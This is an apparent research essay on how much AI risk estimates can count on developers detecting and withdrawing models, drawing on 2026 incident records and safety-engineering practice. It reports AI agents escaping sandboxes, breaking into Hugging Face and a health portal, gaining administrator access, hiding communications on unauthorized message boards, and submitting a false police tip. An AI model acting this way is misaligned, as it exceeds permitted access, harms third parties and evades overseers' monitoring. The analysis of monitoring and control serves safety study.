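Other recent proposals have a similar structure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the volume of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the deployment's controls, and the severity of that harm. A fast response would lower the second probability. But that probability could be 5% because staff stop nearly every failure in time or because most failures are harmless anyway, and only the first explanation would justify crediting rollback.

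One developer does score timing directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes its formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Higher values are worse, so a harm that is hard to detect gets a high detectability value. The reviewers gave the definition of the method 0%, partly because the developer didn't explain how it arrived at the scores. A deeper problem with using the formula as a guide to rollback is that it ignores how fast harm builds up. Halving the last bracket halves the risk whether the harm takes an hour or a year to build up, although detection within a day would prevent most of the year-long harm and none of the hour-long one.

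Older industries use event trees, which avoid this problem. An event tree starts from an initial fault and branches at each point where a safety system or an operator might succeed or fail. An analyst can put "staff withdraw the model before the data leaves" on a branch and estimate its probability by comparing how long the withdrawal and the data transfer would take. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method's large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, but caution that it works best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. They find no consensus on what counts as state of the art in AI risk modeling, even though the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for state-of-the-art methods.

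### The developers' case for counting response

The case for counting on a developer's response is strongest when the pathway to harm is slow. Clymer and colleagues argue that the developer has time to act if a novice needs months to cause harm, and that continuous testing gives a current estimate of risk instead of one made at release.

In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would, without any human intending it, take actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk to be very low but not negligible. It found its evidence strongly reassuring about pathways that require the model to act reliably for a long time without being detected, and less reassuring about one-off actions.

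The reasoning is that Opus 4 made frequent errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and was poor at hiding what it was doing. If it often attempted something complicated and harmful, it would probably fail visibly often enough for staff to notice the tendency and add safeguards. Longer plans also give monitoring more chances to catch them. For example, if monitoring has a 20% chance of flagging each harmful step, independently of the others, a 20-step plan has a 99% chance of being flagged at least once. A single harmful action has a 20% chance of being flagged, and the flag comes after the action is complete.

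Anthropic weighs four kinds of reassurance for each risk pathway: the model's capabilities, its goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behavior, and anything specific to the pathway. It doesn't combine these into a precise probability because staff did not think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. A reader therefore can't separate the contribution of response from the rest, or tell how much higher the risk would be if Anthropic were slower to detect and respond.

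METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the report, including the passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version. But the report's conclusion can't be extended to much stronger models. Anthropic expected that relatively near-future models might be able to subvert many of its tests and safeguards. It also excluded two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from the report's conclusions.

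OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks risks whose harms are instantaneous or irremediable, so slow harms that can be repaired are less likely to qualify. A developer that follows the framework should expect rollback to prevent a smaller share of the harm from tracked risks than from ordinary incidents.

### The case against

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, include detection in their formula and still conclude that it can't deal with the worst harms. The two are economists in the US Federal Reserve system, writing in their own names, and they adapt the method banks use to estimate losses on loans. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times the reach of the agent that takes it. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where

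ψ = P(detected in time) × P(repaired, given detection)

If staff detect 90% of harmful actions in time and can repair 80% of those, ψ is 72% and 28% of the harm remains. This is close to a rollback credit, although it combines the speed of the harm and the speed of the response into a single probability of detecting the action in time.

The paper warns that the factors get worse together, because an attacker makes harmful actions more likely, suppresses the records that would reveal them, and extends what the agent can reach. In a simulation with illustrative parameters, the expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the factors' separate averages. Attacks set off only 3% of the episodes but 98% of the worst 1%, so a developer who measured ψ on accidents would leave out nearly all of the worst episodes.

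Nagaraj and Lee prove that, for irreversible harm, no budget for detection and repair can bring the risk within an acceptable limit, so the developer has to make the harmful action impossible. The proof takes as an axiom that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which makes the conclusion hard to avoid. The axiom fits a payment that nobody can recall or a database that an agent deletes in one request.

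The axiom is less convincing when a warning comes before the irreversible event, because the developer may then withdraw the system in time to prevent it. If the harm itself is the first sign of trouble, rollback comes too late to prevent that harm.

Clymer and colleagues exclude fast harms from their argument, so they would not necessarily disagree with Nagaraj and Lee about them. The two papers differ on how many serious harms come with a usable warning, and neither has data on that.

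### Answering the timing objection

Barrett and colleagues address a practical version of the dispute in their safety case for the fictional robot maker. They promise to take down the coding agent if it turns out to be scheming, then raise three objections to that promise.

One objection to the safety case is that harmful code could reach a product while staff are still detecting and responding. Reviewing new code before it is added to the product addresses most of this objection. The review makes the safety case depend less on a fast take-down, although it doesn't make the take-down faster.

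The agent may also become more capable during the three months for which the safety case is valid, so monitoring that was good enough in the first week might not be by the tenth. The company therefore ties its claim to a particular model version, set of tools and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but can't add it to the product until the company has repeated its tests. The same rule would suit a rollback credit, because a stopping time measured with one model may not hold for its successor.

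The hardest objection is that a take-down can't reach robots that customers already own. A confirmed detection would trigger an audit of every shipped version that contains the agent's work, followed by a recall if the audit failed. Physical controls on the robots limit the damage in the meantime.

They have not yet gathered the evidence for this, but they specify what it should be. The company would trigger a real alarm, carry out the take-down, and record how long the suspension takes and whether the quarantine catches everything it should. It would also record how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong. For problems spread over several contributions, it would measure the detection delay by the number of contributions the agent makes before the alarm. This tracks the build-up of harm better than a count of days when an agent's output varies from week to week.

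## What records of AI incidents show about delays and stops

Replays and targets describe how quickly a developer expects to respond. The best evidence of how long responses actually take is a set of dated accounts that AI companies, police and journalists published in 2026. The table covers eight episodes. "Unknown" means the accounts cited below give no date.

| Incident | Onset | Alert | Decision to stop | Withdrawal | Already irreversible |
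|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | Sept. 20, 2026 | 15 minutes later | Unknown | About 2.5 hours after staff began reviewing the alert | At least 20 messages |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | Hugging Face: unknown. OpenAI: July 19 | Hugging Face: unknown. OpenAI: July 19 | Hugging Face: probably by July 16. OpenAI: from July 19 | Theft of credentials and some private data |
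| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health portal | June 18, 2026 | Aug. 11 | Unknown | Unknown | Access to private files |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | May 24, 2026 | June | Unknown | June 22 | Unknown |
| Claude sends police a false tip | July 18, 2026 | Sept. 28 | Sept. 28 | Sept. 28 | The tip, which went to spam |
| Anthropic's contractors use models without bioweapon filters | May 2025 | Probably April 2026 | Unknown | April 2026 | Unknown; a review found no clear misuse |
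| Contractors use Anthropic's models without permission | Several weeks before the alert | April 2026 | Unknown | Within 90 minutes of the alert | Anything they learned |
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unknown | Unknown | June 12, 2026 | Unknown; the deadline was reportedly 90 minutes | Unknown |

### A fast alert and a slow stop

On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training on a search task found a way to send messages to a public chatbot, although its environment was supposed to have no internet access. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring detected this about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run then continued for about two and a half hours. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet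 access* that the run should have stopped automatically and that someone eventually stopped it by hand.

The stopping time was therefore about 168 minutes, and detection took 15 of them, or 9%. (If the two and a half hours began at onset, detection took 10%.) It isn't clear how the rest divides between decision time (C) and withdrawal time (W). The delay was decision time if the automatic system never issued an instruction to stop, and withdrawal time if it issued one that had no effect. OpenAI would have had a different fault to repair in each case.

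If the agent would otherwise have kept sending messages at a steady rate for 24 hours, stopping it after 168 minutes gives a credit of 88%. Instant detection followed by the same slow stop would have raised the credit only to 89%, while stopping the agent at the alert would have raised it to 99%.

The live alert took half as long as the alert in OpenAI's replay of the July break-in. But the live response failed at the stop, which the replay hadn't tested.

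The 15-minute figure also comes from only one case. OpenAI then found others in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route, and Mediafax reports that monitoring had rated some of them less severe than the company expected. In some cases, staff or software had taken an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it hadn't got out, although its requests had reached the outside service.

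One of the messages asked for the capital of France, so the delay did little damage. But stopping the run could not take back anything the agent had sent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* likewise warns customers that an action may finish before monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo it.

### When the victim stops the harm first

Two organizations stopped the July break-in at Hugging Face at different times. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's agents first gained control of Hugging Face servers on July 11. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity without knowing where it came from. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The company began stopping the evaluation runs that day and connected them to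 the intrusion on July 20.

If Hugging Face had ended the intrusion by July 16, the horizon L for that harm was at most about five days, while OpenAI took eight days to begin stopping its runs. In that case S was longer than L, and OpenAI's rollback prevented none of the harm to Hugging Face. The stop may still have prevented other harm. From July 13 the agents were also attacking OpenAI's internal networks, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to a research cluster. The two harms had different curves and stopping times, so a single value of S for the whole incident would be wrong for at least one of them.

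In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The seven weeks after the team saw the behavior count as decision time if the team could have stopped the runs, and as detection delay if it couldn't. A better monitor would have helped little in May, because the team had already seen the behavior.

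OpenAI also made a correction that didn't last. Its security team opened an incident on July 5 and over the next three days closed off one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the message board. On July 8, the day the rebuild was completed, the agents regained internet access and created a new message board. If a log ended W with the rebuild, it would show a successful withdrawal three days before the agents took control of Hugging Face's servers.

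### Incidents that took weeks or months to find

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, posing as someone who might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, and stopped the testing process then. Anthropic told the police on October 7, nine days after the discovery.

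No rollback could have prevented Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, because submitting the form took a single action. Rollback could only have prevented later submissions by the same process. Police found the tip in their records marked as spam, and it had never reached an investigator, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Something at the police end had blocked the harm, but officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

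S does not include the nine days before Anthropic told the police, because the process had already stopped. But a slow notification still lowers q, the share of the harm that can be repaired. If the tip had reached detectives, they could not have discarded it until they knew it was false.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to a health services portal and opened some private files. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered the incident 54 days later, in a review of its models' activity, and informed the Australian government 30 days after that. The authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

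Long delays like these partly reflect how the companies found the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions that the company found by rereading evaluation transcripts. Anthropic published them nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. A review of old transcripts can find only old incidents, so the delay depends on when somebody decides to do the review. If a developer reviewed all its transcripts every 90 days and missed nothing, incidents starting at random times would go undetected for 45 days on average.

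A fast response can follow slow detection. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at its data-labeling vendors had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. If it had been open for three weeks, those 90 minutes were 0.3% of the stopping time. Quoting only the response time could make this incident look better handled than the one on September 20, even though that run stopped in under three hours.

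### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic uses automated filters called classifiers to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models or rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 133 million exchanges went unfiltered, from roughly 50,000 people whom outside vendors had vetted.

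The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. An estimate based on the assumption that monitoring would catch what the filter missed would therefore have been wrong for this traffic. Anthropic said the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us."

After Anthropic learned of the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' side of every conversation for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

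That is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, then by the rule of three up to a tenth of them, or nearly 40, could contain misuse. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. The search could also have missed harmful conversations, and the published figures include no estimate of how many.

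These records show how long the exposure lasted but not how much harm it caused. If traffic was steady, contractors had about 400,000 unfiltered exchanges a day, and noticing the fault after a week could have prevented 98% of the total. That figure is a share of exchanges rather than harm, so it can't serve as the rollback credit. If no misuse occurred, the expected harm in the formula's denominator never occurred either, and this episode can't show what share of it an earlier stop would have prevented.

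Because of the gap, Anthropic has revised its February 2026 rating of the risk in this category from very low to low. It had published that month's risk report while the filters were still off and had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

### A withdrawal by government order

The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards lifted, comes closest to isolating the withdrawal time, W. The US government made the decision and Anthropic only had to carry it out. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. If Anthropic met that deadline, W was at most 90 minutes.

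OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Anthropic had to cut off access, while OpenAI had to put an earlier version in place for people still using the product. The time a shutdown takes is therefore not a good estimate of the time it takes to restore an old model.

The total stopping time is unknown because no evidence establishes when any harm began. The government disclosed no specific national security finding, and Anthropic maintained that nobody had shown any harm.

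Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass the government had cited. Users had been without the model for 19 days. The harm done by a withdrawal, K, builds up over the whole outage, so basing K on the 90 minutes would leave out almost all of that harm.

### Stops in 1,213 recorded incidents

Perez, a law professor, studied a much larger set of records, the AI Incident Database. It is a public catalog of reported harms and near harms that would not have happened without an AI system, and it held 1,480 incidents as of May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop his method and excluded another 187 because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. These include none of the incidents in the table above, all of which became public later.

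| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No stop: one was available but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| No stop: one was possible but absent | 632 | 52% |
| Private decision, such as a developer's withdrawal | 76 | 6% |
| Order from an agency or government | 58 | 5% |
| Court order | 41 | 3% |
| Cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 3% |
| Built-in technical stop | 32 | 3% |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or 80%. Of the 241 stops, only 76 were private decisions, the kind most like a developer's rollback, and 32 were built-in technical stops, the nearest thing to a kill switch. Perez judged that in every case a stop was feasible, at least in principle.

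Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. For each incident, both read the same reports and, without seeing the other's answers, recorded what had stopped the system and whether a stop had been feasible. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained cases and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%.

Some of that agreement was due to chance, because most incidents had no stop and two coders who each answered "no stop" most of the time would often match. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. The first figure implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of cases.

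Perez settled some disagreements himself and others by fixed rules. Where neither applied, he chose the answer less favorable to his thesis that AI systems are rarely stopped, so he recorded a stop. Deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%. That share was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that the models coded identically and that needed no correction. The models can also give the same wrong answer. Perez reread 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

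The finding that most incidents had no stop therefore seems reliable as a description of the database. The count of 340 unused stops is less certain, because the coders often disagreed about whether a stop had been available or merely possible, for example when an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. If no other rule settled such a case, Perez counted the stop as available, so 340 may be too high.

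Even so, the 340 unused stops are a reason not to treat a stop button as evidence of a short stopping time. Together with the 241 stops that did happen, they suggest that people used an available stop in only about two cases in five.

The 632 cases without an available stop are harder to apply to rollback. Perez concluded that 506 of them lacked a legal power or duty to stop the system and only 126 lacked the technology. A missing legal power or duty matters to a regulator who wants to force an unwilling company to act. But a developer claiming rollback credit promises to act voluntarily, so the lack of a legal power doesn't show that the promise would fail.

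The count of 506 legal gaps also depends on a coding rule. Perez instructed Claude to class harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, and Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Withdrawing a model leaves every copy of a deepfake in circulation, whatever the law requires, and this is the main difficulty deepfakes pose for rollback.

AI agents, meaning systems that act over several steps with little supervision, account for a small part of the database (120 incidents). Of these incidents, 32% were stopped, compared with 18% of those involving systems that Perez classed as non-agentic. In 35 agentic incidents a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of these the missing element was technical. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots. Six cases are too few to show how often developers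 will be able to stop hosted agents.

### Why 80% unstopped does not mean a credit of 20%

Perez doesn't claim that rollback fails four times out of five, and the database can't support that reading of the result.

One reason is that he doesn't count a withdrawal after a completed harm as a stop. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez coded the incident as having no stop because nothing interrupted the collision. Rollback credit would include any later collisions that the withdrawal prevented. In the earlier example of a fault that causes nine fatal crashes, a withdrawal after the first crash received a credit of 79%, but it could still count as no stop under Perez's rule.

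The rule also seems hard to apply consistently. Perez does count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. In both cases, the first harm had already happened and the operator's decision could prevent only later ones.

Successful rollbacks may also never reach the database. A developer who notices a fault within minutes and restores the previous version may have harmed no one and have no reason to tell anyone. Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred and developers stopped 600 of them. If the public heard about 10% of the stopped incidents and 60% of the others, a database would contain 60 stopped and 240 unstopped cases. Unstopped cases would make up 80% of the database, as in Perez's data, even though developers had stopped 60% of all incidents.

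Unnoticed harms bias the record in the other direction. Philadelphia's police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged dozens more incidents in the two months after it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. A July count of the company's public incidents would have left them out.

Companies also have some control over what becomes public. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the posts began on May 24 and the activity ended on June 22, after a moderator had noticed it. OpenAI acknowledged the episode only in September, after outside researchers had published a report on it, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly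 used a German wiki website*, reports that the company stayed quiet for weeks. OpenAI has since promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behavior, which could make later records more complete and so raise the number of recorded incidents even if the agents behaved no worse.

Even a complete database would not show how much harm stops prevented if it only counted them, because an automatic cutoff in the first second and a court order after five years each count as one stop. Suppose the stopped incidents would otherwise have caused a share w of all the harm, and the stops prevented a share c of that. The credit for stops, meaning the share of all harm they prevented, is then w × c. If 20% of incidents were stopped, the credit could be 1% or 81%. It would be 1% if the stopped incidents were small ones that carried 2% of the harm and the stops prevented half of it. It would be 81% if they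 were the largest incidents, carrying 90% of the harm, and the stops prevented 90% of it.

### Which parts of the formula the records can supply

Incident records are most useful as evidence about stopping time. The dates in the table rule out any estimate that assumes every stop will take less than an hour. A mean or percentile calculated from them would be unreliable, because the cases became public for different reasons and the total number of incidents is unknown. The slow stop on September 20 shows that an automatic stop can fail, but estimating how often would require OpenAI to also publish how many times it had worked.

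For D in particular, a developer should separate live detections from those made in later reviews. The average of 15 minutes and 54 days is about 27 days, which describes neither a working monitor nor a review. Every incident a review uncovers is one that live monitoring missed or that staff failed to act on, so reviews can also give a minimum for the harm that escapes monitoring, if someone rates how serious each incident was.

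The harm curve is much harder to reconstruct. A few accounts include a total, such as 20 messages or 133 million exchanges, but not how it grew. The wiki is the exception because its edit history dates each change. Somebody could use it to plot the posts by day, although that would show the number of posts, not the harm they did. If the 17,000 posts came evenly over 30 days, ending the activity after a week would have prevented 77% of them. If most came in the first few days, the figure would be much lower.

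L and H(L) can be measured only from incidents that ran their course. Perez's 972 unstopped cases could therefore be more useful than his 241 stops for estimating rollback credit, although his coding doesn't record how long each incident lasted or how much harm it did. A researcher could return to the original reports, pick out the systems that a developer could have withdrawn, and record when the harm began, when it ended and how many people it affected at each stage.

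## What safety engineering and product withdrawals show

The published AI incidents are too few to show how often a stop would come in time. Engineers in older industries face the same question about alarms and emergency shutdowns, which also act only after something has gone wrong. Their rules limit how much they can lower a risk estimate to account for such a safeguard.

### The time a hazard allows

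Chemical engineers start with the process safety time, which runs from a failure to the hazardous event it would cause if no safety system acted. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimated it for part of a chemical plant:

time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) / rate of change

One compressor had an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C. If a fault raised the temperature by 4°C a minute, operators would have ten minutes to respond between the alarm and the limit.

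Real temperatures and pressures rarely change at a constant rate, so Akintoye and Harrow checked their estimates by simulating three faults. They compared the results with a guideline that operators need at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. In all three simulations, operators had much less time than that, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that the alarms could not count as a layer of protection.

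If half of all crews could respond within ten minutes, the credit formula would count an alarm that gave ten minutes' warning as preventing half of the accidents. The engineering rule undervalues such an alarm, but it doesn't require the analyst to guess how many crews would be fast enough.

The standard definition counts time from the failure, while the formula counts it from the alarm. The compressor normally runs at 62°C, so if it heats up by 4°C a minute, it reaches the alarm temperature in 4.5 minutes and the limit in 14.5. Operators who need 12 minutes would seem to have enough time when it is counted from the failure, but they have only 10 minutes after the alarm sounds. An AI developer could make the same mistake by comparing the time from alert to withdrawal with the time from onset to harm.

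Engineers can gain time to stop a tank from overflowing by setting its alarm at a lower level. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* is a report by Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, written after a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed and exploded in 2005. It gives the example of a tank 20 meters high that holds 10,000 cubic meters and fills at up to 1,200 cubic meters an hour. An automatic shutoff takes two minutes, during which another 40 cubic meters flow in and raise the level by 8 centimeters. The shutoff therefore has to trigger at 19.92 meters or lower. If an operator needed 20 minutes to stop the flow, the alarm would have to sound 80 centimeters below the top. An AI developer can likewise gain time by acting on earlier, weaker warning signs, but this produces more false alarms.

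According to the same report, a large cloud of petrol vapor can persist in very light wind and explode some time after the overflow has stopped. An analyst who assumed that the risk ended with the overflow would leave out this committed harm.

### What a protection layer has to prove

In layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often a fault will occur and multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. For example, if staff do a task every week and make a dangerous error 1% of the time, they will make an average of 0.52 errors a year. A safeguard with a failure probability of 0.1 would reduce the resulting accidents to 0.052 a year. For a single hazardous event, that is the same as a rollback credit of 90%.

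The British report allows a safeguard to count as a layer only if it is:

- effective, meaning that it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer;
- independent of the original fault and of every other layer;
- auditable, meaning that tests and records can show that it still works.

A stop button fails the first test if nobody will press it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts transit station, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button nearby. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

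Two originators of layer of protection analysis (LOPA) explain in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) that one work group can't serve as two layers in the same scenario. If the same on-call team reviews automated alerts and user complaints, the two reviews aren't independent, so an AI developer can't multiply their failure probabilities.

The British report also limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for an operator's response to an alarm. For an ordinary alarm, the claimed probability of failure can't be below 0.1, however good the individual parts are, and it should be higher if the operator would be under time pressure. Claiming a lower figure requires a formal assessment under a stricter standard. Even then, the group does not accept a claimed reduction of 99% or more if the safeguard depends on an operator. According to *Benchmarking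 Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allowed a 99% reduction.

Under the British standard, a developer could therefore claim at most a 90% chance of preventing a single catastrophe with a rollback that waits for someone to answer an ordinary alert. The cap is a convention, not a measurement, so it can't show that 90% is right for AI, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims more.

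Testing matters because a safeguard that is rarely used can break without anyone noticing. If it fails at a rate λ and staff test it at intervals of T, it will on average have been broken for half an interval by the time they find out, so

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

A shutdown system that fails once in ten years and is tested once a year will be out of action 5% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.4%. These figures are correct only if every test would reveal a fault, and tests that cover only part of the system will miss some.

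Testing only a relief valve, which releases excess pressure from a vessel, can miss failures elsewhere in the system. Bridges and colleagues report that in several companies' studies the relief valves had failure probabilities between 0.1% and 2%. But a separate valve on the same pipe, which had to be open for the relief valve to work, was closed 1% to 4% of the time, despite a tag marking it as sealed open. In response, the committee that wrote the industry's guidelines set the failure probability of the whole arrangement at 10% until a site could prove that it did better. An AI developer also has to test the whole chain from alert to withdrawal. OpenAI's training run of September 20, 2026, for example, did not stop automatically as it should have.

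Bridges and colleagues find that most of the companies they deal with test their equipment but have no program for testing how people respond to critical alarms. They hold that a safeguard deserves no credit unless the company maintains it well enough to achieve the claimed reliability and keeps records that show this. They sell consulting on the method, but here they criticize its misuse. The British report calls for much the same evidence, including emergency exercises.

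### The shortest time to harm in a car

Carmakers use a stricter measure of the time available, called the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) quotes its definition from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. The interval is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, and the vehicle has to detect the fault and react within it.

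Because the interval is defined as a minimum, the situation in which a fault could cause harm fastest determines it. Suppose a steering fault could cause a crash within 0.2 seconds on a motorway but would take at least two seconds in a car park. The interval is 0.2 seconds, so a safeguard that takes half a second is too slow, even though it would be fast enough in the car park, where the driver may spend much of the time. An average over all driving would not show this.

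Engineers then divide the interval into time for detection and time for reaction. If detection takes 0.15 of the 0.2 seconds, the reaction can take at most 0.05 seconds. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that the standard requires this division but gives very little guidance on how to do it.

The interval is also hard to measure. Jones and colleagues explain that engineers can record exactly when a fault begins, but have relied on subjective judgment to decide when the hazardous event begins. They instead give the vehicle a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as its speed, its distance from other objects and the visibility. They introduce a fault, measure how long the score takes to pass a chosen threshold, and use the shortest time found for each hazard. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and the tests may miss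 a shorter time.

An AI agent with access to a live database deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds. For such an agent, this interval would be at most nine seconds, which is too short for any rollback that waits for a person.

### The chance that nuclear power plants recover too late

A nuclear reactor needs electricity to cool its core even after it shuts down. If a plant loses power from the grid and its emergency generators fail, the operators have a limited time to restore power before the core is damaged. Analysts therefore estimate the probability that the outage will last longer than the time available.

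In the early 1990s, Buell calculated the probabilities of recovering power after an outage at the Dresden nuclear plant in Illinois (*Recovery of Power Probabilities for Dresden IPE*). He used outage data for plants with similar grid connections and weather, taken from a study by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

| Time since grid power was lost | Probability that it is still out |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24.8% |
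| 2 hours | 6.2% |
| 4 hours | 3.0% |
| 8 hours | 1.4% |
| 16 hours | 0.6% |

If the core could last four hours, recovery would come too late 3% of the time, which corresponds to a credit of 97%. The real deadline depends on what else has failed. (The regulator's data gave no figure for one hour, so Buell interpolated it.)

The table also shows why the analysts didn't extrapolate from typical outages. About 94% of outages end within two hours. If 94% of those remaining ended in each further two hours, only about 0.0014% would last eight hours, but the figure in the table is a thousand times higher. Long outages have different causes from short ones, and Buell assumes that restoring power after the most extreme weather takes at least 24 hours. A developer's quick rollbacks may likewise reveal little about a rare slow one. This is also why a mean recovery time isn't enough.

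Ignoring uncertainty about the deadline can also understate the risk. If the core is equally likely to last two hours or eight, the chance of recovering too late is the average of 6.2% and 1.4%, or 3.8%. Using the average deadline of five hours would give 2.5%, about a third too low.

A late recovery can still be useful. Buell's method includes a second deadline, after which the containment building around the reactor would fail. Suppose the core is damaged after four hours and the containment fails after 16. Of the outages that last four hours, about a fifth also last 16 (0.6% divided by 3.0%), so in about four cases out of five, power would return in time to save the containment. AI incidents can have two deadlines too. Stopping an agent after it has stolen passwords may still prevent it from using them.

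These figures are old. *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide, Gentillon and colleagues, 2005) updated the analysis for US plants, so the Dresden table is best read as an illustration of the method.

The US rule on blackouts, as published by FindLaw, requires a nuclear plant to withstand a total loss of power for a specified period, which depends partly on how long it will probably take to restore power. An AI developer could similarly delay irreversible actions, such as large payments, for longer than it usually takes to detect and stop a fault.

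### Time available and time required

The same comparison applies when people are the safeguard. The US regulator asked Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine how analysts should estimate the probability that an operator needs more time than is available. Both times vary, so the method treats each as a distribution:

P(too late) = P(time required > time available)

This is the race between stopping and harm described earlier, with an operator's task in place of the rollback. In one NRC example, set in a confined space, the operator has 60 seconds, and the time required follows a bell curve. Suppose the task takes 45 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of ten seconds. The operator would then be too late 7% of the time, even though the average leaves 15 seconds to spare. If the time available also varied independently around 60 seconds, with the same standard deviation,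 the operator would be too late 14% of the time.

Operators can have enough time and still respond wrongly, so analysts estimate the chance of a mistake separately and combine it with the chance of acting too late. If an operator is too late 7% of the time and otherwise misreads the situation 5% of the time, the total failure probability is 1 − 0.93 × 0.95, or about 12%. The British report adds that estimates of the time required should allow for inexperienced operators and for experienced ones who have never seen the alarm.

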